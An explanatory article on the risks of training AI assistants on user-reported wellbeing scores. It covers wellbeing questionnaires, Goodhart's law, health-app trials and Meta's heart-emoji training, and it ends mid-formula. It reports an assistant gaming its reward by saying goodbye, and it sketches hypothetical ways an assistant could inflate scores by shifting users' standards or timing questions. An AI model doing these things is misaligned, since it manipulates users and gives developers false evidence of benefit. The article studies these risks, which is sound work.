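# Risks of training AI assistants directly on user-reported wellbeing scores

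## What would it mean to train an assistant on wellbeing scores?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers people's messages in ordinary language. Developers build one by training a language model to predict text and then adjusting it to give useful replies. Part of that adjustment uses scores to make high-scoring replies more common. Training an assistant on wellbeing scores would mean taking those scores from users' own reports of how they are doing. The assistant would then favour replies after which people report better mood, fewer symptoms or more satisfaction with life.

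A wellbeing score here is a number for a user's mood, symptoms or satisfaction with life, which the user gives directly or someone computes from the user's answers. An approval rating, such as a thumbs-up, records the user's judgement of a reply or a conversation. The two can differ, because a user may like a reply but feel no better for it, or resent one and be glad of it a month later.

### The scores

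Psychologists and doctors wrote the standard wellbeing questionnaires long before AI assistants existed. The PHQ-9, or Patient Health Questionnaire, is a depression checklist that Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested on 6,000 clinic patients. Its nine items match the nine diagnostic criteria for depression, including thoughts of death or self-harm. The WHO-5, which Per Bech developed in Denmark in the 1990s, covers general wellbeing in five positive statements, and WHO (2024), the World Health Organization, now publishes it for anyone to use. The Satisfaction With Life Scale asks people to judge their lives as a whole. The University of Illinois, in *Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*, describes it as a measure of "global cognitive judgments" that takes about a minute, and the Harvard School of Public Health explains how to score it. A single question can measure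 momentary mood. In *The reciprocal effects of physical activity and happiness in adolescents*, participants received one at random moments of the day and answered by putting a finger on a slider.

| Score | Sample item | Period | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" | Last two weeks | Nine items, 0–3 each; total 0–27; higher is worse |
| WHO-5 | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | Last two weeks | Five items, 0–5 each; sum times four gives 0–100; higher is better |
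| Satisfaction With Life Scale | "In most ways, my life is close to my ideal" | Life as a whole | Five items, 1–7 each; total 5–35; higher is better |
| Momentary mood | "how happy you are at this moment" | Now | One slider, 0–100; higher is better |

These numbers measure different things. In its recommended questions for official surveys, the OECD separates life evaluation, affect (how people feel) and eudaimonia (roughly, a sense of meaning and purpose), and puts mental health in its own module. In the study of adolescents, answers on the mood slider correlated at only 0.30 with answers to "Overall, how do you usually feel?" (1 would be a perfect correlation). A developer who trains on momentary mood is therefore not training on life satisfaction or anything very close to it.

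A score also doesn't show what caused it. A woman widowed three weeks ago and a man with untreated depression can both score 16 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the lower limits of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. To check the scale, mental health professionals who had not seen the scores interviewed 580 of the patients who had completed it. Of the 41 patients with major depression, 36 had scored 10 or more, but so had 67 others, 33 of whom had no depressive disorder. Kroenke and colleagues therefore expect a clinician to rule out physical causes, a history of mania and normal bereavement before making a diagnosis.

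Some therapists already use such scores to guide treatment. In routine outcome monitoring, clients fill in a short questionnaire at regular intervals, often at every session, and the therapist sees the results. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that compare a client with earlier clients and alert the therapist when symptoms are much worse than expected. Therapists seem to need this help. In one study that the review covers, they predicted that 3 of 550 patients would deteriorate, and 40 did. But the average benefit is small, at 0.15 standard deviations of symptom reduction in the most comprehensive meta-analysis, of 58 studies, and trials often judged success by the same questionnaire that the therapist had been reading. With these systems, the therapist or the client interprets the score and decides whether to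 change the treatment. Training an assistant on the score changes its behaviour before anyone has interpreted the score.

### From score to behaviour

The technique is called reinforcement learning. Reduced to essentials, it is a loop:

1. The model replies to a message. Its choice of words involves some chance, so on another run it might have replied differently.
2. A score arrives and serves as the reward, the number that training changes the model to increase.
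3. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that replies that preceded high rewards become more likely and replies that preceded low ones become less likely.
4. The loop starts again with the slightly altered model.

In an earlier stage of training, the model learns to reproduce good examples word by word. In reinforcement learning, nobody writes out the right reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that this method works on whole replies and conveys only which ones are better. Developers adopted it because many goals are hard to specify. For example, it is easier to ask a lonely person how they feel after a conversation than to write down beforehand what the assistant should tell them. But the outcome then depends almost entirely on what the score rewards.

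Real users seldom leave a score. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained at Meta on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply, and only about one message in a thousand received one. A heart measures approval rather than wellbeing, but few users would answer a wellbeing questionnaire either. Developers fill the gap with a reward model, a second model that reads a conversation and predicts the score it would have received. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples, each with a reply, up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and a label for whether the user had left a heart. They raised the share of examples with a heart to a tenth so that the model had enough of them to learn from. It could then rate any reply, including those no user had seen. During training, the assistant wrote four candidate replies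 to a prompt, and the algorithm updated it on the highest-scoring one. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety.

The same method would apply to wellbeing scores, but developers would also have to decide how much of each score to attribute to each reply. Users leave a heart on a single reply, whereas a weekly questionnaire follows perhaps forty replies and everything else that happened that week. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, the reward model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users left hearts. But wellbeing scores may well be both very long-term and unrelated to particular replies, and Han and colleagues caution that either property can make a signal much harder to model.

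Developers also usually hold the model near its starting point, by subtracting a penalty for drift. The quantity that training increases is then

reward = predicted score − λ × drift,

where drift measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from the original model's, and the developer sets λ. A large λ keeps the assistant much as it was, while a small one lets it go wherever the predicted score leads.

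### Goodhart's law

In this scheme, the assistant trains on a prediction of a questionnaire answer, and the answer itself stands in for how the person is doing. Both are proxies, meaning measurable quantities used in place of the thing one cares about. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy that tracked its target can stop tracking it once someone optimises the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". The popular version, which Lambert also gives, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is too strong, because it implies that the proxy always fails.

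*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour, called the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy breaks that correlation and serves the true goal less well than the base policy did. One example is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is average speed. While the automated cars drive as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained the cars to raise average speed, the correlation broke down and total commuting time increased. They saw the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in training a language model from human feedback.

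A wellbeing score would start out as a reasonable proxy for wellbeing. Among people who use assistants today, those with higher WHO-5 scores are presumably doing better on average. But that correlation would come from conversations with assistants that weren't trained to raise WHO-5 scores, so it is weak evidence that the scores would still track wellbeing if an assistant were trained to raise them.

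*Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, requires only that the measure correlate imperfectly with the goal. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will pick some tall players who play badly, and a developer who selects for high mood ratings selects partly for people who answered on a sunny morning. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes behaviour outside the range in which anyone observed the correlation. An assistant might develop a way of talking that no earlier assistant had used, and there would then be no data on what a high score means after such a conversation. The user's life might have improved, or the user might now judge the same life by a different standard, which psychologists call response shift.

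Optimising a proxy can do varying amounts of damage. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as G, the proxy as M and the discrepancy between them as ξ, so that G = M + ξ. Among cases with ever higher M, the expected value of G may climb to its maximum, in which case optimising the proxy was harmless. It may also stay below the maximum or sink to the minimum. The outcome depends on how ξ behaves when M is very high, which nobody can determine from a wellbeing questionnaire. Lambert is more pessimistic about practice and calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" when the reward comes from a learned model, though Lambert also says that true quality typically improves before it declines. Some training on a wellbeing score could therefore do users good, but the score keeps rising both before and after true quality peaks.

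### Reward, audit and alarm

A developer can use the same questionnaire in quite different ways. Suppose a user, Ines, talks to an assistant most evenings and fills in the WHO-5 every Sunday. One Sunday her answers add up to 13, or 52 out of 100. Her mother goes into hospital that week, and the next Sunday her answers add up to 9, or 36 out of 100.

Suppose the developer uses the change in score from one week to the next as a reward. Ines's week then earns −16. The training algorithm makes the replies she received that week slightly less likely for all users, however good those replies were, and nobody at the company hears about the hospital. Across many thousands of users, accidents like this should largely cancel out, because a mother's illness doesn't depend on what the assistant writes. But if one of the assistant's own habits regularly raises people's answers, that effect doesn't cancel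 out, and training strengthens the habit. The algorithm cannot check whether the answers rose because people's lives improved.

In an audit, the developer trains the assistant without using the questionnaire. Afterwards, staff compare the average scores of people who used the old version and people who used the new one. Ines's 36 is one of thousands of scores, so it has little effect on the average. If users of the new version score lower, staff look for the reason and decide whether to release that version. A measure used to evaluate a trained system but not to train it is called a held-out audit metric.

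An alarm, by contrast, is a rule that uses one user's answers to prompt further assessment or help for that user. WHO treats a score below 50 as an indication for further assessment, so Ines's 36 would set it off. The assistant might ask how she is and point her to a local service, or a nurse might call her. A nurse would quickly learn about the hospital, and might conclude that Ines is sad for good reason and needs a lift to the ward more than she needs a therapist.

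Reward-based training leaves out the reader, and audits and alarms restore one or at least make room for one. However, the same score can serve as both reward and audit. Han and colleagues used their reward model both to train the assistant and to predict whether a new version would please users, and they recommend it as a check before release. A developer who builds twenty versions and always ships the one with the best audit score is optimising that score too, although choosing among twenty versions involves less optimisation than Meta's training runs, which took on the order of 10,000 steps.

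## Why use wellbeing scores as reward, and has anyone done it?

Developers already train assistants on signals from users, and the main argument for wellbeing scores is that they would be better than those signals. Approval ratings and measures of engagement, such as clicks and time spent, can rise while a user's life gets worse. Someone who talks to an assistant until three in the morning to avoid thinking about his debts scores high on engagement, and he may well give every reply a good rating.

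*AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, a blog post by amandango, argues that technology companies in general profit by giving people more of what their behaviour suggests they want. Up to a point this is good for people, who often pay for things that improve their lives, but they also binge-watch television when they would be better off reading a book or calling a friend. amandango therefore proposes asking users, after each conversation with an AI product, how it made them feel, whether it left them more able to make their own choices and how far they achieved what they came for. A public dashboard would rank products by the answers, which would push companies to optimise for them. amandango concedes that data over many years would be better, but answers given straight after a chat are much easier to collect.

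Users also know things that aren't in the transcript. An expert reading a conversation about a quarrel between brothers can judge whether the advice was sensible, but only the user knows whether he called his brother and how it went.

Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Listening to the Echo* that expert judgement has a further weakness. Researchers often train emotional-support models on rubrics, which are experts' criteria for a good reply. A model can score well with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that" without making the user feel better, which Ye and colleagues call "hallucinated empathy". They instead base the reward on the user's next reaction. Their model writes several replies, a simulated user reacts to each, and another model ranks the replies based on those reactions and writes a critique. On a benchmark scored from 1 to 5, this raised a small open model's score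 from 2.10 to 2.27, while the same model scored 2.02 after training with a standard reinforcement-learning method. The benchmark's rating for mood improvement rose only from 1.21 to 1.26.

These gains are small, and the reward didn't include any real person's reaction. The paper's illustration also suggests that immediate reactions can reward flattery as easily as a rubric rewards stock phrases. In it, a user's presentation has failed. Stock sympathy scores 8.5 out of 10 on the rubric but only 4 based on the user's reaction, and the user feels better after being told, "You worked really hard, you're already great!" The risk of rewarding flattery is a reason to wait longer before asking users how they feel.

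### An opt-in wellbeing mode

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the fullest proposal along these lines in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They want providers to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that is "optimized and evaluated for long-term well-being". Ordinary preference training would remain for coding, summarising and other tasks where users can judge success at once. The new mode would be for relationships, hard decisions and personal goals, where what people want to hear often differs from what serves them.

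Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and not wrong in itself, but repeated over weeks, it can lead the user to put off looking at the situation honestly. No rating of a single reply would penalise the answer, but a question asked a month later might.

Anderson and colleagues would therefore contact consenting users again after days or weeks. They would first use the answers for evaluation and then, "where validated, as training signals". For evaluation they suggest established questionnaires, including the Satisfaction With Life Scale, and outcomes specific to the decision at hand. This is more cautious than rewarding an assistant for high life-satisfaction scores. But a lot depends on the validation, and Goodhart's law applies here too. Follow-up answers that match interviews or later events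 before training may stop matching them once the assistant is trained on those answers.

The paper describes three grades of training signal. The easiest to collect needs no follow-up, because developers would score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as whether it helps the user tolerate ambiguity, invites them to see another person's point of view or keeps emotional support separate from endorsement. This scoring method is a rubric, so the complaint about hallucinated empathy applies to it too. Anderson and colleagues accept that researchers would first have to validate these markers against outcomes that matter.

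A value model costs more. It reads part of a conversation and predicts how things will eventually turn out, so that the assistant need not wait a month for its reward. In one technique, called potential-based shaping, each reply earns a bonus in addition to the eventual reward:

bonus = predicted outcome after the reply − predicted outcome before it.

If the prediction rises from 4 to 6 on a ten-point scale of how clearly users will see their situation, the reply immediately earns a bonus of 2. Over a whole conversation, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving only the first, which the assistant cannot affect, and the last, which developers fix in advance. The bonuses therefore speed up learning without changing which behaviour earns the most overall. They don't improve the target, so if the question asked a month later is a poor one, the value model helps the assistant learn the wrong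 thing faster.

The signal that takes the most work to collect compares whole conversations by their outcomes. Training would favour conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity over those that left users saying "I wish I'd seen it sooner". This avoids having to work out which reply made the difference, but it requires collecting outcomes over time. The comparison is also less clean than in ordinary preference training, where two replies answer the same message, because one user may report less regret than another simply for having had an easier problem.

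The paper also answers several objections, including that follow-up answers will be sparse, noisy and biased, and that collecting them at scale invites surveillance. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult and ask that follow-ups be voluntary, collect as little data as possible and have privacy built in. They add that developers currently optimise for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits those effects. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that engagement is a poor reward. A noisy follow-up could be a poor reward too, and the problem might be harder to notice because a rising wellbeing score looks like good news.

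Another objection is paternalism, since the company would train the assistant on its own idea of a good life. The proposed remedy is to let users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks with them or a coach who challenges them. The assistant would briefly justify any pushback, and users could overrule it or leave the mode. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. The provider would also still choose the outcome measure, and a coach trained to reduce regret may behave quite differently from one trained to raise cheerfulness. Their demand that providers disclose what each mode is optimised for partly addresses this.

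It would be easier to leave training alone and change only the product, for instance by adding modes and warnings. Anderson and colleagues expect a model trained for approval to keep undermining such features. This is plausible, but their position paper includes no experiment to test it.

### Health apps trained on mood and stress

Some small health apps have already used self-reported feelings as a reward. They grew out of recommender systems. *PopTherapy* (Paredes, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) describes one built to learn which stress exercises suited which person and moment. After four weeks, participants reported fewer depression-related symptoms and said they had learned simple new ways to deal with stress. But these systems tended to settle on the same few exercises, which then worked less well.

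In *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping*, Ben Yehuda, Gilad-Bachrach and Udi (2024) tried to solve that problem with a WhatsApp chatbot for 29 parents of young children. The chatbot asked for a stress rating from 1 to 7, suggested an exercise of up to a minute and asked for another rating ten minutes later. The reward was the fall in the rating. To avoid repetition, the algorithm assumed that an exercise's benefit depends on how long the person has been using it or has gone without it.

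The exercises seemed to help. In the first two weeks, people who received randomly chosen exercises reported an average fall in stress of 0.38 points, while seven people who only rated their stress reported a slight rise. The evidence that the learning algorithm added anything is weaker. In the second two weeks, 16 people received exercises chosen by the algorithm and ten received random ones. Among those who had received random exercises from the start, the average fall was 0.57 points with the algorithm and 0.42 without it. The paper concludes that the algorithm was superior, mainly because its effect held up better from week to week. However, its results did not differ significantly from those of random choice in the first two weeks, and people accepted 44% of its prompts, compared with 49% of the random ones. On a longer stress questionnaire, the average score across all participants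 fell from 18.3 to 16.0 over the four weeks, but by then everyone had received exercises, so there was no untreated group for comparison.

A much larger trial had less encouraging results. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,121 adults who received text messages for 60 days. The researchers wrote 192 tips in six categories, such as helpful thinking and distress tolerance. Three hours after each tip, participants received the question "What is your mood right now from 1 to 9?" To raise these ratings in one group, an algorithm updated a separate statistical model for each person every morning, then chose a category of tip, or no tip, and a time of day. A second group received random tips at random times, and a third received only the mood question.

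Momentary mood was thus the reward, and two standard questionnaires served as held-out audit metrics.

| Group | Average fall in depression score (PHQ-8) | Average fall in anxiety score (GAD-7) | Mood questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm chose tips | 3.14 | 2.94 | 74% |
| Random tips | 2.50 | 2.10 | 76% |
| Mood question only | 2.66 | 2.18 | 81% |

The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without its question about death and self-harm, and the GAD-7 is a similar checklist for anxiety. The algorithm's group improved most on both, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.23 for depression and 0.053 for anxiety). After seeing the main result, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues split the sample by severity. People with mild depressive symptoms did better with the algorithm than with random tips, by 1.18 points, but people with more severe symptoms did not. Because this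 comparison came after the main result, it is tentative and needs testing in another trial.

The researchers suggest that answering a daily mood question may itself help people, and that one person's ratings, some of them missing, may be too little data for an algorithm to learn from. The message counts support the second explanation. People in both groups received each category of message about eight times on average, with similar ranges, although the researchers saw somewhat more variation in the algorithm group. The algorithm may barely have optimised mood at all, so the trial doesn't show that strong optimisation fails to relieve depression. The outcomes chosen for the trial also don't show whether mood ratings rose more in the algorithm group.

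Other projects have trained on data from earlier studies. *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions* (2020) describes using such data to learn which ways of managing emotions to recommend, partly to generate ideas for later trials. *Responsible data selection method for algorithmic personalization of health apps* applies reinforcement learning to reports of emotion and tiredness from an app used by 2,974 people aged 12 to 25, who answered fewer than a fifth of the questions. The algorithm multiplied a reward by 0.7 for each step into the future, so a benefit five steps away counted for about a sixth as much as an immediate one.

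Algorithms in this field can learn from measured behavior instead of self-reports. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, a trial protocol for patients with chronic back pain, uses daily step counts as feedback so that an algorithm can learn how much support to give. Encouraging words raise a step count only if they get the patient to walk more, but steps are a narrow measure of how someone with back pain is doing.

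The health apps show that developers can build a reward from reported feelings. They are weak evidence of what an assistant would learn from one, because their algorithms chose from a short list of options that people had written and checked. The texting algorithm had seven options and three time slots, so the worst it could easily have learned was to text people at times when they tend to be cheerful anyway. An assistant writes its own replies, so it has many more ways to raise a score, some of which would not be good for the user.

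### Large assistants trained on reactions and engagement

No developer has publicly reported training a large general-purpose assistant on users' symptom or life-satisfaction scores. The published work at scale uses reactions and engagement, and Anderson and colleagues find that existing alignment work does not make long-term wellbeing a training target. Companies disclose only part of how they train their models, so one may have trained on such scores privately.

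Meta's training on heart emojis is one example. Han and colleagues used this approval rating as a proxy for satisfaction. They chose the heart over the thumbs-up partly because it correlated more strongly with engagement, measured by whether new users were still active in their second week. They then trained three versions of the assistant with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts.

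In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive one 28% more. Hearts are so rare that the larger gain amounts to about 28 extra per 100,000 replies. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, the conversations where a wellbeing reward would matter most.

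The model also learned to game the score by saying goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% and 2.8% in the other two versions, which both asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

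The change was subtler in a sample reply to an unhappy user. The baseline ended by asking what was on the user's mind, while a version that the reward model preferred ended by saying that tough times are temporary and then listing support services. Different users might need different replies, and we can't tell from the predicted number of hearts which was better for this one.

Han and colleagues limited the problem mainly by lowering the weight on hearts, and saw no obvious gaming at a moderate weight. They noticed the goodbyes because a repeated word is easy to count. If a wellbeing reward taught an assistant to steer people away from painful subjects, the behavior might not produce a repeated word that researchers could count.

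Meta has optimised for engagement more directly in its social chatbots, which play characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions. The main training reward came from paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or leave a thumbs-up helped select further training examples. The team judged each release by engagement breadth (roughly, how regularly people used the chatbots) and depth (how much they used them when they did). In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

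Wellbeing is one of the conversation topics in the paper, but the measures of success don't include users' reports of it. The share of the chatbots' replies that sounded positive rose from about 45% to 60%.

Version 12 was the exception among the eight releases. The reward model trained on user conversations scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, while its counterpart for internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Among real users, breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model could not score reliably, and they now treat any such rate above 65% as a warning. They could see the failure within a week because changes in engagement show up that quickly. A developer who cared about life satisfaction six months later would need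 six months to find a similar mistake, and might have released several more versions by then.

OpenAI has moved towards longer-term measurement, at least in its public statements. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. That measure can't distinguish a person who comes back every night because the assistant helps from one who comes back because she can no longer decide anything alone.

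OpenAI, which had withdrawn an overly agreeable update earlier that year, also said that it was improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term", beyond whether users liked an answer in the moment. A similar concern motivates wellbeing rewards. However, OpenAI didn't mention a wellbeing questionnaire in the statement or say that it would use the new measurements in training.

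## Can an assistant raise the score without improving the person's life?

A better life usually raises a wellbeing score, but so can other things. The main argument against using the score as a reward is that training would find those other things. It has three premises:

1. People's answers depend on more than their wellbeing.
2. An assistant can affect the other things that the answers depend on.
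3. Training strengthens whatever raises the score most cheaply, meaning the habits that raise it most for the least change in the assistant's behaviour.

If all three conditions hold, the assistant will learn to raise scores partly by gaming them, unless improving people's lives is the easiest method.

Suppose Tomas, who has just moved to a new city, rates his satisfaction with life at 5 out of 10. An assistant could help him arrange regular evenings with people he likes. That improves his life by half a point, and he reports 5.5. Or it could keep mentioning that most newcomers are lonelier than he is. His life stays the same, but he now judges it by a lower standard and reports 6. If the reward is the change in his score, the assistant earns 0.5 for the first approach and 1.0 for the second.

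Suppose the assistant starts by using the first habit in 90% of such conversations and the second in 10%. Users' scores rise by 0.55 on average, of which 0.45 reflects real improvement in their lives. If training moves the assistant entirely to the second habit, the developer's chart shows the average rise nearly doubling to 1.0, but the real improvement falls to zero.

An assistant that did both for the same user would earn 1.5 points, so training would favour doing both, and Tomas would keep his half point. The habits compete when conversations are short or when one undermines the other. For example, a man who has come to see lonely evenings as normal has less reason to ring anyone.

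These numbers are invented. Whether real answers behave like this depends on how much an assistant can influence the user's mood just before the question, the standard the user applies when answering, what the user is willing to admit, and when and how the question is asked.

### Mood and context

*Weather Matters; Climate Doesn't* reports that when people answer the same wellbeing question twice in one day, their answers correlate at only 0.6 to 0.7. Their lives can hardly have changed in between. Much of the difference is probably random, and training could exploit only influences that consistently push answers in one direction.

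Sunny weather is the best-known candidate for something that raises reported life satisfaction without improving people's lives. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983), a research assistant phoned students in Illinois on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Answers were 1.7 points higher on sunny days, on a ten-point scale, but only if the caller had not drawn attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore proposed that people treat their current mood as information about their lives unless they notice an irrelevant cause for it. If so, an assistant could raise a user's reported life satisfaction by telling a joke just before the user answers the question.

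The weather finding has replicated poorly. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) finds an effect of roughly zero in an Australian survey with 90,000 observations. It also reports that *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (Lucas and Lawless, 2013) found no effect among a million Americans, even when the weather was unusual for the season. Some other large surveys show small effects, but none comes near 1.7 points, which would be more than the usual gap between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse. The studies claiming that finding a dime or receiving a chocolate bar raises life satisfaction share an author with the weather study and need the same caution.

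Simonsohn notes that the failed replications don't refute the theory about mood, because the weather barely affects mood. Half an hour of warm conversation may affect mood more.

There is stronger evidence that context matters. In 2008 the polling company Gallup began asking 1,000 Americans a night to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Every interview that year opened with questions about politics. In January 2009 Gallup dropped those questions for a random half of respondents. The economist Deaton found that this half placed their lives about 0.6 of a rung higher than the other half. For comparison, unemployed people were 0.8 of a rung below people in full-time work. When Gallup inserted a question about satisfaction with one's personal life between the political questions and the ladder question, the difference between the two halves fell below 0.1 of a rung.

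Gallup later revised its 2008 average from 6.5 to 6.8. The uncorrected figures had suggested that Americans' wellbeing was back to its January 2008 level by the end of 2010, but part of that apparent recovery came from a change in the questionnaire. Deaton's corrected figures suggest that wellbeing had not returned to that level.

Stone, Walentynowicz and colleagues (2022) found the same kind of effect among 4,500 online workers and in a nationally representative sample of 906 people. One of the remedies they tried reduced the effect in the first sample, but they could not replicate that result in the second.

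The effect also varies from person to person. *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation* (Deaton and Stone, 2016) found that a question about the direction of the country lowered people's ratings of their own lives only if they disapproved of that direction. African Americans rated their lives higher after a question about President Obama's performance. A pollster has to ask everyone the same questions, but an assistant can learn which subjects cheer up each user and discuss them at length.

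Some measures seem less vulnerable than others. In the Gallup data, the political questions had no detectable effect on whether people reported smiling or enjoying themselves the day before, and they raised reports of stress by only 1.7 percentage points. But the questions about these feelings came later in the interview, further from the political ones, which may explain why the effects were so small.

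The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) recommends putting wellbeing questions near the start of a survey and never straight after questions that may provoke strong emotions. Asking for a wellbeing score at the end of a chat about a divorce goes against both recommendations.

### Changing the standard

A change in the user's standards can last longer than a mood. In a 1979 educational study, Howard and colleagues evaluated a programme designed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard's team suspected that participants had changed their standard of what counts as dogmatic, as Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) recount in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*.

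The team called this response shift. Sprangers and Schwartz later applied the idea to patients adapting to serious illness in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research* (1999). They proposed that people's answers can change because their standards, priorities or understanding of the question have changed. The patient examples below follow Vanier and colleagues, and the last column is hypothetical.

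| Form | What changes | Example from patients | What an assistant might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The standard behind a number | A man rates his back pain 5 out of 10. Then a kidney stone shows him what severe pain is, and he rates the same back pain 3. | Keep comparing the user with people who are worse off |
| Reprioritisation | How much each part of life counts | After a disabling car crash, friendships matter more to a woman's quality of life and physical ability matters less. | Play down whichever part of life is going badly |
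| Reconceptualisation | What the concept includes | After a depression, a patient counts exhaustion as part of mental health. | Redefine a good life as a calm one |

Vanier and colleagues treat these three changes as possible causes and define response shift itself as the part of a change in score that real change doesn't explain. Leaving out random error,

change in score = change in wellbeing + response shift.

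*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* illustrates this with a patient called Bill, who rates his pain at 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he decides that the first rating should have been 6. By his revised rating, 1 point of the 3-point drop was relief and the other 2 came from a change in how he rated pain.

Researchers call Bill's second rating of the past a then-test. It relies on memory, and people who expect to have improved may remember their earlier state as worse than it was. An assistant that often told Tomas how much he had improved could therefore lead him to rate his past too low, and the then-test would show an improvement that hadn't happened.

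*Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies, links recalibration to comparisons with earlier health, with people in poorer health and with prior expectations. An assistant can prompt any of these comparisons in conversation.

In trials of therapy, response shift has usually had little effect on the results. Cognitive behavioural therapy aims to change how patients think about their problems, so it is a good place to look for response shift. *Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue* (Müller, Verdam and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed three trials with 452 patients. In each trial, the weight of one item on the fatigue questionnaire changed among treated patients but not among untreated ones. Adjusting for this shift did not change the estimated benefit of therapy.

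*Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* (Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, 2021) covers therapies for insomnia, for depression in people with diabetes and for loss of meaning after cancer. It reports signs of response shift in every treated group and some untreated ones, but the shift had only a marginal effect on the results. It also cites an earlier study of students who received CBT from school counsellors, in which recalibration did inflate the apparent benefit.

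These results count against the second premise, but less than they first seem to, because nobody had picked the therapies from thousands of variants for raising the score. The statistical method can also miss shifts, because it compares a questionnaire's items with each other and detects a shift when one item changes differently from the rest. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* lists its assumptions, including that the shift affects only a minority of items and that most people shift in the same direction. If an assistant lowered Tomas's standards equally on all five items of the Satisfaction With Life Scale, the method would record the higher score as a real improvement.

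### Candour and timing

Users can also keep the same standards but report something other than their actual judgment. The OECD notes that people report higher wellbeing by phone than face to face and tend to report the lowest wellbeing in web surveys, although the differences may be small. It also stresses privacy, because some questions are sensitive. A user who has confided in an assistant for months may find it harder to be blunt with it than with a web form, and may not want to seem ungrateful.

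An assistant could also raise scores by making honesty unpleasant. Suppose it stops the conversation and sends a list of hotlines whenever a user mentions despair. Users might learn to tick "not at all" on the PHQ-9, and their scores would improve. An assistant that made people comfortable enough to admit how badly they were sleeping would get worse scores, even if admitting it was the first step towards getting help. No study cited here measures the size of this effect, so it is more speculative than the effects of context.

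Timing is the easiest problem to fix. Answers about feelings vary with the day of the week and the season. If the questionnaire appears in the chat, an assistant could learn to bring it up after good news or introduce it with "you've made such progress this week". Meta's assistant similarly learned to say goodbye to get heart reactions. The developer can prevent this by setting the wording and date in advance and sending the questionnaire separately. That should also weaken the effects of mood and context, but it does little about the standards people use to judge their lives or how candidly they answer.

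### What training would reinforce

The first premise is well supported. The second is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The third is about training, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states it mathematically.

In the usual model of reinforcement learning, one fixed function assigns a reward to each action in each situation. Carroll and colleagues let that function depend on the user's cognitive state, written θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the user evaluates what happens. An action can change the situation and can also change θ. A reward of this kind is influenceable. If users score each step in whatever state they are in at the time, training increases

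total reward = R(step 1, θ₁) + R(step 2, θ₂) + R(step 3, θ₃) + …

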